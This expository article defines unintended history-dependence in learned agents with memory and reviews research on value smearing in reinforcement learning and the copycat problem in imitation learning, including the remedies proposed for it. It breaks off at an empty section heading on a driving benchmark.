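# Unintended history-dependence in learned agents with memory, timing or long context

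## What it means for an agent's behaviour to depend on its history

A learned agent shows unintended history-dependence when it acts differently in the same situation because of earlier events that its designers did not mean to influence it. An agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions, which affect what it observes next. Examples include programs that play video games, drive vehicles or control robot arms, and language models that run commands on a computer. A learned agent gets its decision rule from training, by reward or by imitation of recorded behaviour, rather than from a programmer who wrote the rule by hand. Many learned agents also keep some memory of earlier events, because many tasks require it. But a memory large enough to hold the facts a task needs will usually hold other facts too, and these can also affect what the agent does.

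### Policy, history and memory state

At each step t the agent receives an observation o_t (a camera image, a game screen, the output of a command) and takes an action a_t. Its history is the whole sequence up to the present step:

h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, a_{t−1}, o_t)

An agent's policy, π, assigns a probability to each action based on the information available to the agent. So π(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes action a after history h, and π(· | h) is the set of probabilities for all actions after h.

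Few agents store the raw history forever. Instead, they carry a memory state from one step to the next. *Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016) describes this with a memory function, which takes the old memory, the step number and the latest observation, action and reward, and returns the new memory. A recurrent neural network does this by updating a list of numbers, its hidden state, at every step. Language model agents usually work differently. Their earlier observations and actions stay as text in the context window (the text the model can take into account at once), and the model rereads that text before each new action. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) says that the context in effect serves as the agent's state.

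An agent's past can affect its action only through its memory state or the current observation. Two histories that produce the same memory state and observation must therefore produce the same action probabilities. If the memory states differ, the probabilities may differ too, and whether they should depends on the task.

### Tasks that need memory and tasks that do not

A task is fully observed if the current observation contains everything that bears on what happens next. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) gives the example of chess against an opponent who does not change, where a player needs only the current board position, not the moves that led to it, to play well. Strictly, the description of the position must also include castling rights and the information needed for the repetition rule, since both depend on earlier moves. A description of the present is called Markov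 if it makes the rest of the past irrelevant to what comes next.

Suppose the state is Markov and the aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* that some policy that uses only the current state then does at least as well, from every starting state, as any history-dependent policy. Intuitively, two histories that end in the same state lead to the same possible futures with the same probabilities, so an action that is best after one is also best after the other.

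The result guarantees that some optimal policy ignores the past, but not that every optimal policy does. If two routes to a goal are equally short, a robot that alternates between them based on which one it took last time earns as much reward as a robot that always turns left. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) assumes that in tasks with a fixed end, the state includes the step number. This assumption is necessary because the best action can depend on how much time is left. For example, a player with five seconds left should shoot from positions where a player with ten minutes left should pass.

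A task is partially observed if the current observation leaves out something the right action depends on. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) study a clear example with robot arms in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*. A block starts on one of two trays, and the robot lifts it and must return it to the same tray some steps later. When it does, both trays are empty, and the image, joint positions and instruction are the same whichever tray the block came from. If the block is equally likely to start on either tray, a policy without memory can choose the correct one at most half the time.

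Tasks differ in how far back the agent must remember. A single snapshot of moving objects doesn't show their speed, but Hutter notes that in classical physics their locations at two consecutive times are enough to predict what follows. Shi and colleagues treat such tasks as having a fixed look-back period. They show that partially observed tasks need not have one, because however many past observations are added to the state, even older ones can carry information about what is hidden.

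In principle, a partially observed task can always be made fully observed by treating the entire history as the state, as Zhang and Jiang (2024) note in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions*. But this creates a very large number of states. With 10 possible observations and 4 possible actions, there are 40^10, or about 10^16, different sequences of ten observation-action steps, and an agent will meet only a tiny fraction of them in training. A more compact choice is a belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state given the history. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1996), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, show how to extract a finite-memory controller from the solution in some cases. In practice, designers tend to give a network some memory and let training determine what it stores.

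### The intended summary

A history grows at every step, so no history ever repeats, as *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) notes. Two situations can therefore count as the same only if someone decides which differences between their histories to ignore.

The intended summary, φ(h), is the part of the history that the designers want the action to depend on. The notation follows Hutter, whose map Φ groups histories by sending those "not worth being distinguished" to the same state. Hutter considers Φ good if it supports a good model of future rewards. The φ used here can be narrower, because designers may know that some past event predicts reward and still not want the agent to act on it.

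With φ in hand the subject has an exact definition. A policy shows unintended history-dependence if there are two histories h and h′ such that

φ(h) = φ(h′) but π(· | h) ≠ π(· | h′).

*MOON* (2026) describes an example in agents that follow language instructions to navigate. The agents keep earlier images, and this history becomes harmful after they stray from the route, because it keeps them on their old course when they need to change it.

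Designers can also get φ wrong. If the designers of the tray robot specified that its behaviour should depend only on the current image, a robot that met this specification could not do its job. Ni and colleagues set out three conditions that rule out this error. The weakest allows a summary to merge two histories only if every action has the same best achievable return after both. A stronger condition requires the summary to predict the expected reward and the probabilities of the next summary. The strongest requires it to predict the next observation instead of the next summary, and also requires that the agent can update the summary step by step. The return from putting the block in the left tray depends heavily on where the block came from, so the current image alone fails even the weakest condition.

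The definition of unintended history-dependence concerns whether an agent's actions change, regardless of whether the change does harm. Chittepu and colleagues searched for short programs that can replace a language model agent's full history with a summary. They required only that the agent succeed as often with the summary as with the history. They rejected requiring the same behaviour as too strict, since many tasks have several successful paths. Across ten families of tasks in two text-based simulated environments, their programs cut the average input by up to 71% in one environment and 57% in the other. They detected no systematic difference in success (+1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to +5.3). These agents could therefore do without much of the text they normally read, but this result doesn't show whether they took the same actions without it.

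### A delivery robot at a crossing

Suppose a delivery robot approaches a crossing and can either slow down or keep its speed. Its designers want the choice to depend on what the camera shows now, so φ(h) is the current camera image. Two histories end in the same image but differ in whether a driver honked at the robot two streets earlier. The robot slows with probability 0.9 if a driver honked and 0.5 if nobody did.

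The usual measure of the gap is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions:

TV = ½ Σ_a | π(a | h) − π(a | h′) |

For the robot this gives ½ (|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = ½ (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. The measure runs from 0, when the two distributions are the same, to 1, when they have no action in common. It also determines how well an observer who sees only the robot's action can guess whether there was a honk. If the two histories are equally likely, the best strategy is to guess "honk" if the robot slows and "no honk" if it does not. This is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a robot whose action does not depend on the honk. In general, the best strategy is right with probability (1 + TV)/2.

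We cannot tell from a distance of 0.4 which of the two behaviours is bad. If the image shows a child near the kerb, a 0.9 probability of slowing is closer to what anybody would want, and the greater worry is that the robot slows only half the time when nobody has honked.

If the operator instead decides that a honk is a sign of dense or impatient traffic, and that the robot should be more careful for some minutes after hearing one, the intended summary becomes the current image together with whether anyone honked recently. The two histories now have different summaries, so the definition no longer compares them. The robot has no fault on this count, even though its network and probabilities are unchanged. Inspecting the network alone therefore cannot establish that a dependence is unintended.

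Summarising a policy's history-dependence in one number requires choosing how to combine the distances for many pairs of histories. One can report the largest distance or the average over pairs the agent is likely to meet, and the two can differ greatly. If honks precede only 1 crossing in 100, the largest distance is still 0.4, but two histories drawn at random differ in the honk only about 2% of the time, so the average is about 0.008. The average is therefore the wrong measure for rare but serious failures.

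Small distances can also add up over a long task. Chittepu and colleagues prove that, in tasks that end in success or failure, the success rates of an agent with the full history and the same agent with a summary differ by at most the sum, over all steps, of the expected total variation distance between their action probabilities. With 20 steps and a distance of 0.01 at each, the success rates can differ by at most 0.2. This is only an upper bound, so large distances may not lower the success rate at all, as with the robot that alternates between equally short routes.

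For the same reason, a good score does not rule the problem out. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) builds on a textbook theorem about fully observed tasks. For any history-dependent policy and any starting state, some policy that uses only the current state and the step number gives each state-action pair the same probability at every step. Suppose honks precede half of all crossings, independently of what the camera shows, and the image is the full state. A robot that slows with probability 0.7 regardless of honks then matches the honk-sensitive robot's overall frequencies (half of 0.9 plus half of 0.5). If reward depends on state and action, the two robots earn the same on average. Telling them apart requires holding the present fixed, changing the history and comparing the actions.

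Total variation distance suits agents that pick from a short list of actions, but it works poorly for continuous movement because two deterministic arm motions a millimetre apart already have the maximum distance of 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how much the movements themselves differ.

### When nobody has written φ down

The difficulty is that φ is rarely written down, although there are workable substitutes. Hutter calls the extraction of the right state from raw observations "an art that involves significant effort by designers". He stresses that relevance depends on purpose, since small nuances in an image do not matter to a driver but matter a great deal to someone buying a painting that may be a copy.

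In a fully observed task, the true state can stand in for φ. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents games in matched fully and partially observed versions with the same underlying rules. In the partially observed Breakout, for instance, the ball disappears. In the fully observed version, the current screen is all an agent needs to play well, so any effect of earlier screens on its behaviour is unnecessary. The true state is the cleanest substitute for φ available, provided it includes the step number when the game has a fixed end. It is also the least useful substitute outside simulations, where nobody has access to the true state.

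For deployed systems, an explicit specification can determine what belongs to φ. If it requires the robot to slow whenever the camera shows a person within five metres of the crossing, then the camera image belongs to φ and a honk two streets back does not. If the robot must also give way for ten seconds after hearing a siren, the last ten seconds of sound belong to φ as well. But specifications have gaps, and one may omit honks only because nobody thought of them.

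The remaining option is to rely on the designers' considered judgement of paired cases. They are shown two histories with the same present and asked whether the agent should act differently. People who could never write out φ in full can often answer this. Zhang and colleagues' audit uses a similar approach. It includes pairs in which the block came from different trays, so the action should differ, and pairs in which the robot only took a different detour, so the action should not. They fixed the scoring rules before looking at the robot's choices, which is sensible because it is easy to find a reason for a difference after seeing it. The weakness of this approach is that it covers only the pairs people have judged and others that resemble them closely enough.

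### What the subject leaves out

Comparing summaries with actions gives four combinations:

| | The agent acts the same | The agent acts differently |
|---|---|---|
| **Same intended summary** | As intended | Unintended history-dependence |
| **Different intended summary** | Possible forgetting | Possible wanted adaptation |

Forgetting is the opposite fault, in which the agent treats histories alike even though they differ in something that should change its action. Wang and colleagues use the term state aliasing for a memory that wrongly maps distinct histories to the same state, and they suspect that too small a memory is one cause. More memory may help in that case, whereas an agent with unintended history-dependence already lets too much of its history affect its decisions.

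The entries in the bottom row are marked "possible" because two different summaries may call for the same action, and a change of action may be the wrong change. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a robot had to choose an empty tray according to where blocks had been earlier. In all 24 pairs of histories, the robot moved differently under the two memories but headed for the same tray. Its memory affected how it moved but not which tray it headed for, so an agent can respond to its past without using it to do the task.

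Wanted adaptation is dependence on the parts of the history that the intended summary φ includes. If a user has asked an assistant to reply in French, later replies should be in French, and an assistant that reverted to English would be forgetting the request. Designers can intend one summary for the style of an action and a narrower one for its substance. For example, a user's stated preference for brevity should affect the length of an answer but not which medicine it recommends.

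Learning by weight updates changes the policy itself, because the weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Everything defined so far can happen with the weights fixed. In that case, restoring the earlier memory state and surroundings also restores the earlier action probabilities, but after a weight update it may not. The distinction is less clear for test-time adaptation, which *ECoMEM* (2026) lists among the ways robot policies keep the past, because it stores history in the weights while the robot is at work. The definition can include such agents if the altered weights count as part of the memory state, but clearing a context window will then not undo the effect.

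### How history gets in

An agent's history can affect its actions in several ways. A recurrent network carries history in its hidden state, and a language model has it in its context window. A clock or step count lets behaviour depend on elapsed time even if the agent remembers nothing else. An agent can also read notes stored at earlier steps. *The act of remembering* (2020) describes agents that observe the contents of an external memory and can take actions to change it, so a policy with no internal memory can still depend on the distant past. Marks left in the environment have the same effect even if no designer planned for them, as when a robot follows its own tyre tracks or a coding agent opens a half-finished file from an earlier session.

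## How reinforcement learning ties decisions to irrelevant past observations

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts its network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The usual measure of performance is the return, the sum of the rewards in one play of the task (an episode), with later rewards counting for less. An agent can earn a high return and still let irrelevant past observations influence its decisions, because the return doesn't measure what those decisions depended on.

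### Why a high return leaves the question open

The expected return of a policy π is an average over the histories that π itself produces. The probability of a complete history is a product of two kinds of terms:

P(o_1) × π(a_1 | h_1) × P(o_2 | h_1, a_1) × π(a_2 | h_2) × …

The P terms depend only on the environment, so they are the same for every policy. Suppose another policy, π′, agrees with π on every history that π can produce. Both policies choose their first action with the same probabilities, so they reach each second observation equally often. The same holds at every later step, so every complete history is equally probable under both policies, and their expected returns are equal. What π′ would do after any other history does not affect its return.

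Suppose a mail robot enters a lobby by the north door in every training episode. It could learn to always turn left at the desk, or to turn left if it entered from the north and right if it entered from anywhere else. Both rules earn the same return until the north door is locked and the robot has to enter another way.

If turning right earned the robot less reward, training it through both doors would reveal the second rule as worse. But if both turns are equally good, the two rules earn the same reward even when training covers every possible history, as with the robot that alternates between equally short routes.

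The network's estimates of future reward have a similar freedom. Many agents learn a Q value for each action, which is the return they can expect if they take that action now, and then pick the action with the highest one. Consider a simplified case with a single value to estimate. The screen shows a number s_t, the true value of the position is s_t, and in training the number always goes up by 1 at each step. Then the estimate

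V = (1 − w) s_t + w (s_{t−1} + 1)

is exactly right for every w. A network can rely on the present screen (w = 0), on the previous one (w = 1) or on a mixture, and its training error is zero in each case. So the training error gives it no reason to prefer w = 0. The choice matters only when the usual relation between past and present breaks. If something garbles the previous screen so that the network reads it as δ too high, the estimate is wrong by wδ, although the present screen is perfectly clear.

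### Matched games with and without full observation

The matched games of POPGym Arcade let researchers look for such a w in trained networks, because the fully observed versions do not require memory. Wang and colleagues built ten games, each with three difficulty levels, two screen sizes, and fully and partially observed versions, for 120 environments in total. Both versions of a game use the same five actions and the same screen format, so one network can play either.

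In the fully observed BattleShip, for instance, the screen marks every square the agent has fired at as a hit or a miss. The partially observed version shows only the mark under the agent's cursor, so the agent has to remember the rest. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The partially observed version hides the cart and pole after the first frame and leaves two arrows that show their speeds, so the agent must work out the positions from the speeds.

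The researchers trained agents with seven kinds of memory. The GRU, MinGRU and LRU are ordinary recurrent networks. The linear transformer and the Gated Delta Net (GDN) store their memory as a table of numbers instead of a list. A test-time training model uses the weights of a small inner network as its memory, and a transformer uses stored past observations. Each agent had a connection that let the current observation bypass the memory, so the policy could ignore it in games that did not need memory. The researchers trained every combination five times from different random starting points.

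Most of the results come from PQN, a simple form of Q-learning that keeps no store of old experience. Wang and colleagues chose it to rule out side effects of more complicated algorithms. They then repeated most of the experiments with DQN, which keeps one, and with PPO, which adjusts action probabilities directly.

### What return hides about memory

Researchers often compare memory designs by their returns on partially observed tasks. But a memory can affect returns by supplying missing information, by adding parameters to the network, or by making training harder. Wang and colleagues define two quantities that separate these effects. Let J(f, π, M) be the expected return of a policy π with memory f on the fully observed version M of a task, J(f, π, P) its return on the partially observed version P, and J(π, M) the return of a policy without memory on M.

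Observability Gap = J(f, π, M) − J(f, π, P)

Memory Bias = J(f, π, M) − J(π, M)

The Observability Gap is the return an agent loses when it has to infer the state from its history instead of seeing it. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) uses a similar comparison to classify benchmarks. It calls a benchmark memory improvable if agents with more state information outperform agents with less, other things being roughly equal. Memory Bias is the change in return from adding a memory where none is needed, so missing information cannot cause it.

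Rearranging the two definitions shows how they combine in the usual score:

J(f, π, P) = J(π, M) + Memory Bias − Observability Gap

Two agents can therefore have nearly the same return for different reasons. On a scale from 0 to 1, GDN averaged 0.469 on the partially observed games and MinGRU 0.471. GDN's gap was 0.090 smaller, but its bias was 0.091 more negative, so the two differences nearly cancelled. The averages here are calculated from the study's game-by-game returns.

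| Memory | Return, fully observed | Return, partially observed | Observability Gap | Memory Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.44 | – | – |
| MinGRU | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| GDN | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| LRU | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.07 | −0.01 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that GDN recovers the hidden state better than MinGRU but has stronger side effects. Results from the hard version of CartPole support the first claim. When the researchers hid the cart and pole, GDN's return fell only from 0.91 to 0.87, while MinGRU's fell from 0.88 to 0.54. But the gap between an agent's returns with and without full observation can also be small because the agent plays both versions badly. In the medium version of Navigator, where the agent must reach a treasure and avoid explosives, GDN scored −0.42 with full observation and −0.29 without it, on a scale from −1 to 1. A network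 without memory scored 0.86 with full observation. GDN had not learned the game, so its negative gap is weak evidence of how well it tracks hidden state.

Adding memory also lowers scores by amounts that vary more than an average shows. In Tetris, all seven memory designs scored about −0.99, close to the minimum, at every difficulty level, while the network without memory scored between −0.21 and −0.57. Leaving out Tetris changes the LRU's bias from −0.01 to about +0.02.

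The researchers also varied memory size in BattleShip and MineSweeper. Larger memories tended to reduce the gap but worsen the bias, so enlarging a memory to prevent forgetting may make the agent more biased in games where it has nothing to remember.

Neither quantity measures history-dependence, because agents with equal returns can use the past differently. Detecting it requires examining the network's internals or changing what the agent remembers.

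### Value smearing

Wang and colleagues looked inside their networks with gradients. The gradient of a Q value with respect to a past frame measures how much the Q value would change if the pixels in that frame changed very slightly. For an episode with observations o_0 to o_n, they add up the sizes of these gradients over all actions for each frame, and call the result for frame t, say, G_t. They then divide by the total for the episode:

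δ(t) = G_t / (G_0 + G_1 + … + G_n)

This gives each frame's share of the influence on the final Q values. Episodes differ in length, so the researchers convert the frame number to a position τ between 0 (the start) and 1 (the end), then average over many episodes to get the Recall Density at τ. In the example with the rising number, the gradient is w for the previous screen and 1 − w for the present one, so the previous screen's share is w. Temporal Range, a related measure, reduces such a profile to one average look-back distance.

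Wang and colleagues found that frames from the first two thirds of the episode had a significant influence on the Q values in every fully observed game. If a policy used only the current screen, all of the influence would come from the final frame. They call the effect value smearing, because the network spreads credit for future reward over observations that carry no needed information. Some of the influence came from frames that showed only an empty board. All the memory designs showed the pattern, and even in the best cases much of the influence came from old observations.

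Smearing is unlikely to be an accident of one training method. The agents the researchers examined most closely, which had LRU and GRU memories, had stable returns by the end of training. Smearing also appeared with DQN, and with PPO the same kind of gradient showed that old observations influenced the action probabilities themselves. When the researchers set the discount factor to zero, so that the network had to predict only the next reward, an LRU agent in the fully observed CartPole still smeared credit over its history. The difficulty of predicting distant rewards therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

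The LRU is the most informative case. Its value estimates depended on old frames, even though it had a connection that would have let it ignore its memory. It played the fully observed games about as well as a network without memory, so its return did not reveal this dependence. The example with the rising number suggests why the dependence arose. Earlier frames in a game usually predict the current one well, so a network can use both without increasing its training error. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the memory and value estimates may have overfitted to the histories that the agent's own policy produced.

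Some of this influence may be justified. An agent in BattleShip can run out of moves, and if the screen does not show how many are left, earlier frames give some information about the number. This objection applies less to the CartPole result with a discount of zero, because the number of moves left has little bearing on the next reward.

A larger problem is that Recall Density measures only the relative size of gradients. If every gradient in an episode were a thousand times smaller, the density would be the same, so a high density on old frames does not show that they have much effect. Old frames could also raise or lower the Q values of all five actions equally, which would leave the agent's choice unchanged. Even if they affect one action more than another, the difference may be too small to change the choice.

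Suppose the rising number gives the Q value for moving left, and the Q value for moving right is always 5. The present screen shows 6 and the previous one showed 5, so the agent moves left. Now suppose something garbles the previous screen so that the network reads it as 1. With w = 0.1, the estimate for left falls to 5.6 and the agent still moves left. With w = 0.5, it falls to 4 and the agent moves right. The gradient with respect to the previous screen is above zero in both cases, but the agent's action changes only when w = 0.5.

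### Recurrent state contamination

Wang and colleagues tested whether smearing affects behaviour by altering an early part of each recorded episode from trained agents and running the altered recording through the same network. They left the later frames unchanged, so any change in the later choices had to come through memory. For each action, they compared the relative Q value, which is the action's Q value minus the average over all actions. Subtracting the average removes any shift shared by all actions and leaves the differences that determine which action the agent picks.

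In the experiments, smearing made agents less robust, even though a network that spreads its attention evenly over 100 frames takes only a hundredth of what it uses from any one bad frame. When Wang and colleagues added noise to a single past frame, the relative Q values of an LRU agent shifted and its preferred action could change. In CartPole, a corrupted frame could still change the chosen action 50 and even 100 steps later. The researchers call this recurrent state contamination. They saw similar effects in PPO agents with LRU and GRU memories and in a DQN agent with a linear transformer.

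The MinGRU's update rule shows how an error can last this long. At each step it computes a new memory state m_t from the old one:

m_t = (1 − z_t) m_{t−1} + z_t c_t

Here c_t is new content and z_t is a gate between 0 and 1, and both depend only on the current input. Suppose two histories differ at step k and are identical afterwards. In a single MinGRU layer, every later step multiplies the difference between their memory states by 1 − z_t. If the gate stays at 0.1, less than 0.01% of the difference remains after 100 steps. If it stays at 0.01, about 37% remains. An agent that sees a treasure's location only in the first frame needs a gate close to zero to remember it, but that gate will also preserve any error in that frame.

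The results with noise are ambiguous because a noisy frame looks unlike anything the agent saw in training, so the part of the network that processes images may produce output too strange for any memory to handle. The researchers therefore also tested agents with the first few frames of an episode shuffled, so that each frame was normal and only the order was wrong. Later choices still changed in BattleShip and MineSweeper with an LRU, and in CartPole with a transformer. The transformer result shows that the problem can occur without a recurrent network.

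These experiments answer the objection that a gradient need not affect behaviour by showing that one bad frame can change a choice 100 steps later. They cover only particular games and memory designs, so they don't establish how often this happens. They also use recorded episodes, so the agent's changed choice doesn't affect what happens next. An agent that moves the cart the wrong way once might correct itself on the next step or might drop the pole, and the recordings can't show which.

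The altered histories are also unusual. Random noise across a whole frame does not occur in these games, and shuffled frames can describe an impossible game, such as a BattleShip board on which a hit appears and then vanishes. The PQN agents still took a random action 5% of the time at the end of training, so they had experienced small detours but not histories like these. The tests therefore show how agents behave under distribution shift, when inputs differ from those in training. Such shifts matter for a robot with a faulty camera, and Wang and colleagues are especially worried about agents that move from simulation to the real world.

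It is a weaker guide to ordinary play, which would be better tested with two normal episodes that reach the same screen by different routes. In the fully observed BattleShip, for example, an agent can fire at the same squares in two different orders and end with the same board and cursor position. If its next shot differed with the same number of moves left, that would be unintended history-dependence without any damage to its inputs. A history swap uses this idea by keeping the present fixed and exchanging one plausible past for another.

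### How much value smearing explains

The experiments support the claim that irrelevant observations can enter an agent's memory and affect its later choices. The evidence that smearing makes agents with memory score worse is weaker. Wang and colleagues offer it only as one possible cause of negative Memory Bias and say that causation is hard to prove. The LRU smeared credit over its history but lost almost no return, so smearing alone is evidently not enough to produce a large loss. Designs with larger losses, such as GDN, may simply be harder to train.

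The agents are better described as using the past as an extra source of information about the present, which becomes misleading when the past is abnormal. The project page, *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade*, overstates the evidence when it describes them as "memorizing noise rather than extracting state". An agent that plays fully observed games as well as the LRU does must extract much of the state from its observations. Earlier frames also aren't noise in the usual sense, because they correlate with the current frame during normal play.

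The results cover networks that started from random weights and learned only from pixels and reward. Wang and colleagues did not test agents that also learn to predict the next state of the environment, but they suggest that this extra training signal might prevent smearing. They also did not test language models. Many language models go through reinforcement learning, but only after learning to predict large amounts of text, where a word from many pages back can be essential. It is still unknown whether reinforcement learning causes the same smearing in them.

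## How imitation learners come to copy their own past actions

Agents that learn from reward can come to depend on old observations because nothing in their training discourages it. Imitation learning actively encourages this dependence. In recordings of a competent driver, for example, the driver's last action is often the best single predictor of the next one.

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. An expert performs the task while a computer records every observation and action. A network then learns to predict the expert's action, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label. If the network receives the last H observations, training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

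Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | o_{t−H+1}, …, o_t)

over the recordings. Training needs no reward and no practice runs, which makes it attractive for cars and robots.

When the history length H is 1, the network receives only the current observation. A larger H should help in partially observed tasks such as driving, where one frame doesn't show speed. But *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites several earlier studies in which H = 1 worked best. Policies with longer histories predicted unseen expert actions better but performed the task worse.

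### Why repeating the last action scores so well

A driving recording might contain 1,000 steps, at each of which the driver either brakes or accelerates. If the driver repeats the last action on 950 of them, the rule "repeat the last action" predicts 95% of the recording correctly. A rule based only on the current traffic light and road might predict 93%, because the driver sometimes reacted to something outside the camera's view. Training then favours the first rule. But when the car is at rest, the last action is "brake", so the rule gives "brake" at every step and the car never moves.

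The rule also scores about 95% on recordings held out from training, so testing on them doesn't reveal the fault. When the light turns green, the rule wrongly predicts "brake", but its next prediction uses the driver's recorded action, "accelerate", as the last action, so it is right again. If the light stays green for 200 steps, the rule makes one mistake on the recording and 200 on the road. Only a closed-loop test, in which the policy's own actions determine what it observes next, shows this difference.

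Accuracy is also a poor way to distinguish between policies that partly copy their past actions. Suppose a policy makes each needed change with probability q per step and is otherwise always right. Its accuracy on the recording is 0.95 + 0.05q. Increasing q from 0.02 to 0.2 raises accuracy only from 95.1% to 96%, but cuts the average wait at a green light from 50 steps to 5.

The network can copy the last action without receiving it as an input, because it can infer that action from its observations. For example, if the scenery has not shifted between the last two frames, the car was standing still, so the driver was braking. Wen and colleagues propose that copying arises when the expert's actions correlate strongly over time and the observations reveal past actions. Driving data easily meet the first condition. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action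 Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used 100 hours of simulated driving, with steering and acceleration on scales from −1 to 1. The squared change in action was below 0.001 on 68.8% of steps and reached 0.1 on only 9%.

### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gave the wider problem its name. Causal confusion is a learner's reliance on something that correlates with the expert's action but does not cause it. The paper's example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, although braking causes the light. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to learn from the pedestrian in the road instead, and it drives better despite having less information.

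To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues displayed the previous action as a small symbol on the screen in three Atari games and added it to the inputs in two control tasks. Imitation learners given this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted held-out expert moves more accurately than the ordinary learners but earned less reward.

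The paper also reproduces another team's results from a driving simulation in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where the extra information was the car's own past path. The policy given this information predicted held-out driving better than the one without it (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied widely, so the drop in distance is the more reliable result.

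De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to search for the inputs that cause the expert's actions. They split the observation into n factors, each of which may or may not be a cause, giving 2^n possible subsets. During training they blank out a random subset each time and add an input marking which factors remain, so that one network learns a policy for every subset. They then either try some of these policies in the environment and favour the subsets that earn more reward, or ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. They fit a simple statistical model to the results, so they do not need to try every subset.

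This method removes whole factors from the input, so it depends on splitting the observation cleanly into factors. In Wen and colleagues' later comparison, it scored below plain behavioral cloning on all four tasks where they could run it, and they attribute this to the splitting step.

### The copycat problem

Wen and colleagues narrowed the suspected cause to the expert's previous action and called the result the copycat problem, which other researchers call the inertia problem. They cloned experts for six simulated robots, hiding the robots' velocities and giving the clones two observations at a time. For each robot, they then trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine, once on the expert's behaviour and once on the clone's.

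The clone was more predictable than its expert in all six cases. For a two-legged walker, the prediction error was 0.0247 for the expert and 0.0046 for the clone. The cloned walker fell over because its right knee kept repeating its last movement. Some clones of a running robot never left their resting position.

Being able to predict a clone's actions from its previous ones is only weak evidence of copying, since a robot that has fallen over also tends to produce repetitive actions. A more informative test is to remove the previous action from the clone's input and see whether it performs better.

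### Taking the previous action away

Wen and colleagues do this with an adversary. An encoder turns the observations into a list of numbers, e_t, and a decoder uses e_t to predict the expert's next action, a_t. The researchers train a third network, the adversary, to predict the previous action, a_{t−1}, from e_t, and train the encoder to make that prediction fail. Because the previous and next actions are usually similar, this alone would also remove much of the information needed to predict a_t. They therefore give the adversary the correct a_t as well. Removing information about a_{t−1} that a_t already reveals then no longer helps the encoder, so training only pushes it to remove the rest. They also add noise to e_t and penalise the encoder for the amount of information it passes on.

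Average reward rose on all six tasks. The walker's rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert, and a hopping robot's rose from 293 to 1,086. With the adversary but without the added noise, the hopper earned more than twice the reward it earned with plain cloning, but its error in predicting held-out expert actions was about ten times as high, so a researcher choosing between the two by held-out error would have picked the worse policy.

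History dropout hides past observations at random during training, so that the network can't always rely on them. ChauffeurNet, a driving system from 2018, hid the car's past positions in half of its training examples. In Wen and colleagues' tests, dropout on past observations lowered the walker's reward to 283. Past-action leakage regularisation, a method from 2023, instead adds a term to the training objective to stop the network overfitting to information that leaks from past actions.

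Adversarial training is hard to scale to camera images, and Chuang and colleagues designed residual action prediction for that case. It uses two networks:

1. A memory network receives the whole history and learns to predict the change in action, r_t = a_t − a_{t−1}. A copy of the last action is no longer the right answer.
2. A policy network receives the current frame and the memory network's internal features, m_t, and predicts the action itself.
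3. A block between the two stops the policy's training signal from altering the memory network, which could otherwise learn the shortcut again.

The aim is for m_t to carry information about the next action beyond what the last action gives. Chuang and colleagues prove a lower bound on that quantity:

I(m_t; a_t | a_{t−1}) ≥ H(r_t | a_{t−1}) − H(r_t | m_t)

Here I is information and H is uncertainty. The first term on the right depends only on the recordings, so training can raise the bound only by making r_t easier to predict from m_t. This doesn't guarantee that m_t contains no information about the last action, as the paper acknowledges.

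They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 25 routes in dense traffic. The scores are average numbers of successful drives.

| Method | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 13.1 | 2.0 |
| Plain history | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| History dropout | 35.6 | 11.3 |
| Adversarial removal | 31.2 | 8.3 |
| Extra weight on steps where the action changes | 41.9 | 16.3 |
| DAgger | 42.7 | 12.0 |
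| Residual action prediction | 52.0 | 25.7 |

History helped here even without a remedy for copying, because the researchers hid the car's speed from the policy. Yet in many of the plain-history policy's failures, the car stopped for an obstacle and never restarted. In another test, Chuang and colleagues used scenes in which a moving car had no reason to stop, and replaced the past frames with copies of the current one so that the car appeared to be standing still. The plain-history policy then chose to stop in 40.9% of cases, and the residual method in 16.2%.

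It is less clear how much of the gain comes from removing the last action. When Chuang and colleagues trained the memory network to predict the last action, which it was supposed to leave out, the system still completed 47.0 drives. That is much closer to 52.0 than to 34.1, so separating the two networks may matter more than what the memory network predicts.

DAgger, the other method in the table, changes the training data rather than the input. It runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and adds the answers to the training set. The training set then includes cars that have waited too long at a green light. With 1,000 such queries, Wen and colleagues' walker reached 2,170, far above any method that used recordings alone. However, DAgger needs an expert who is available to answer.

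### A driving benchmark with altered destinations

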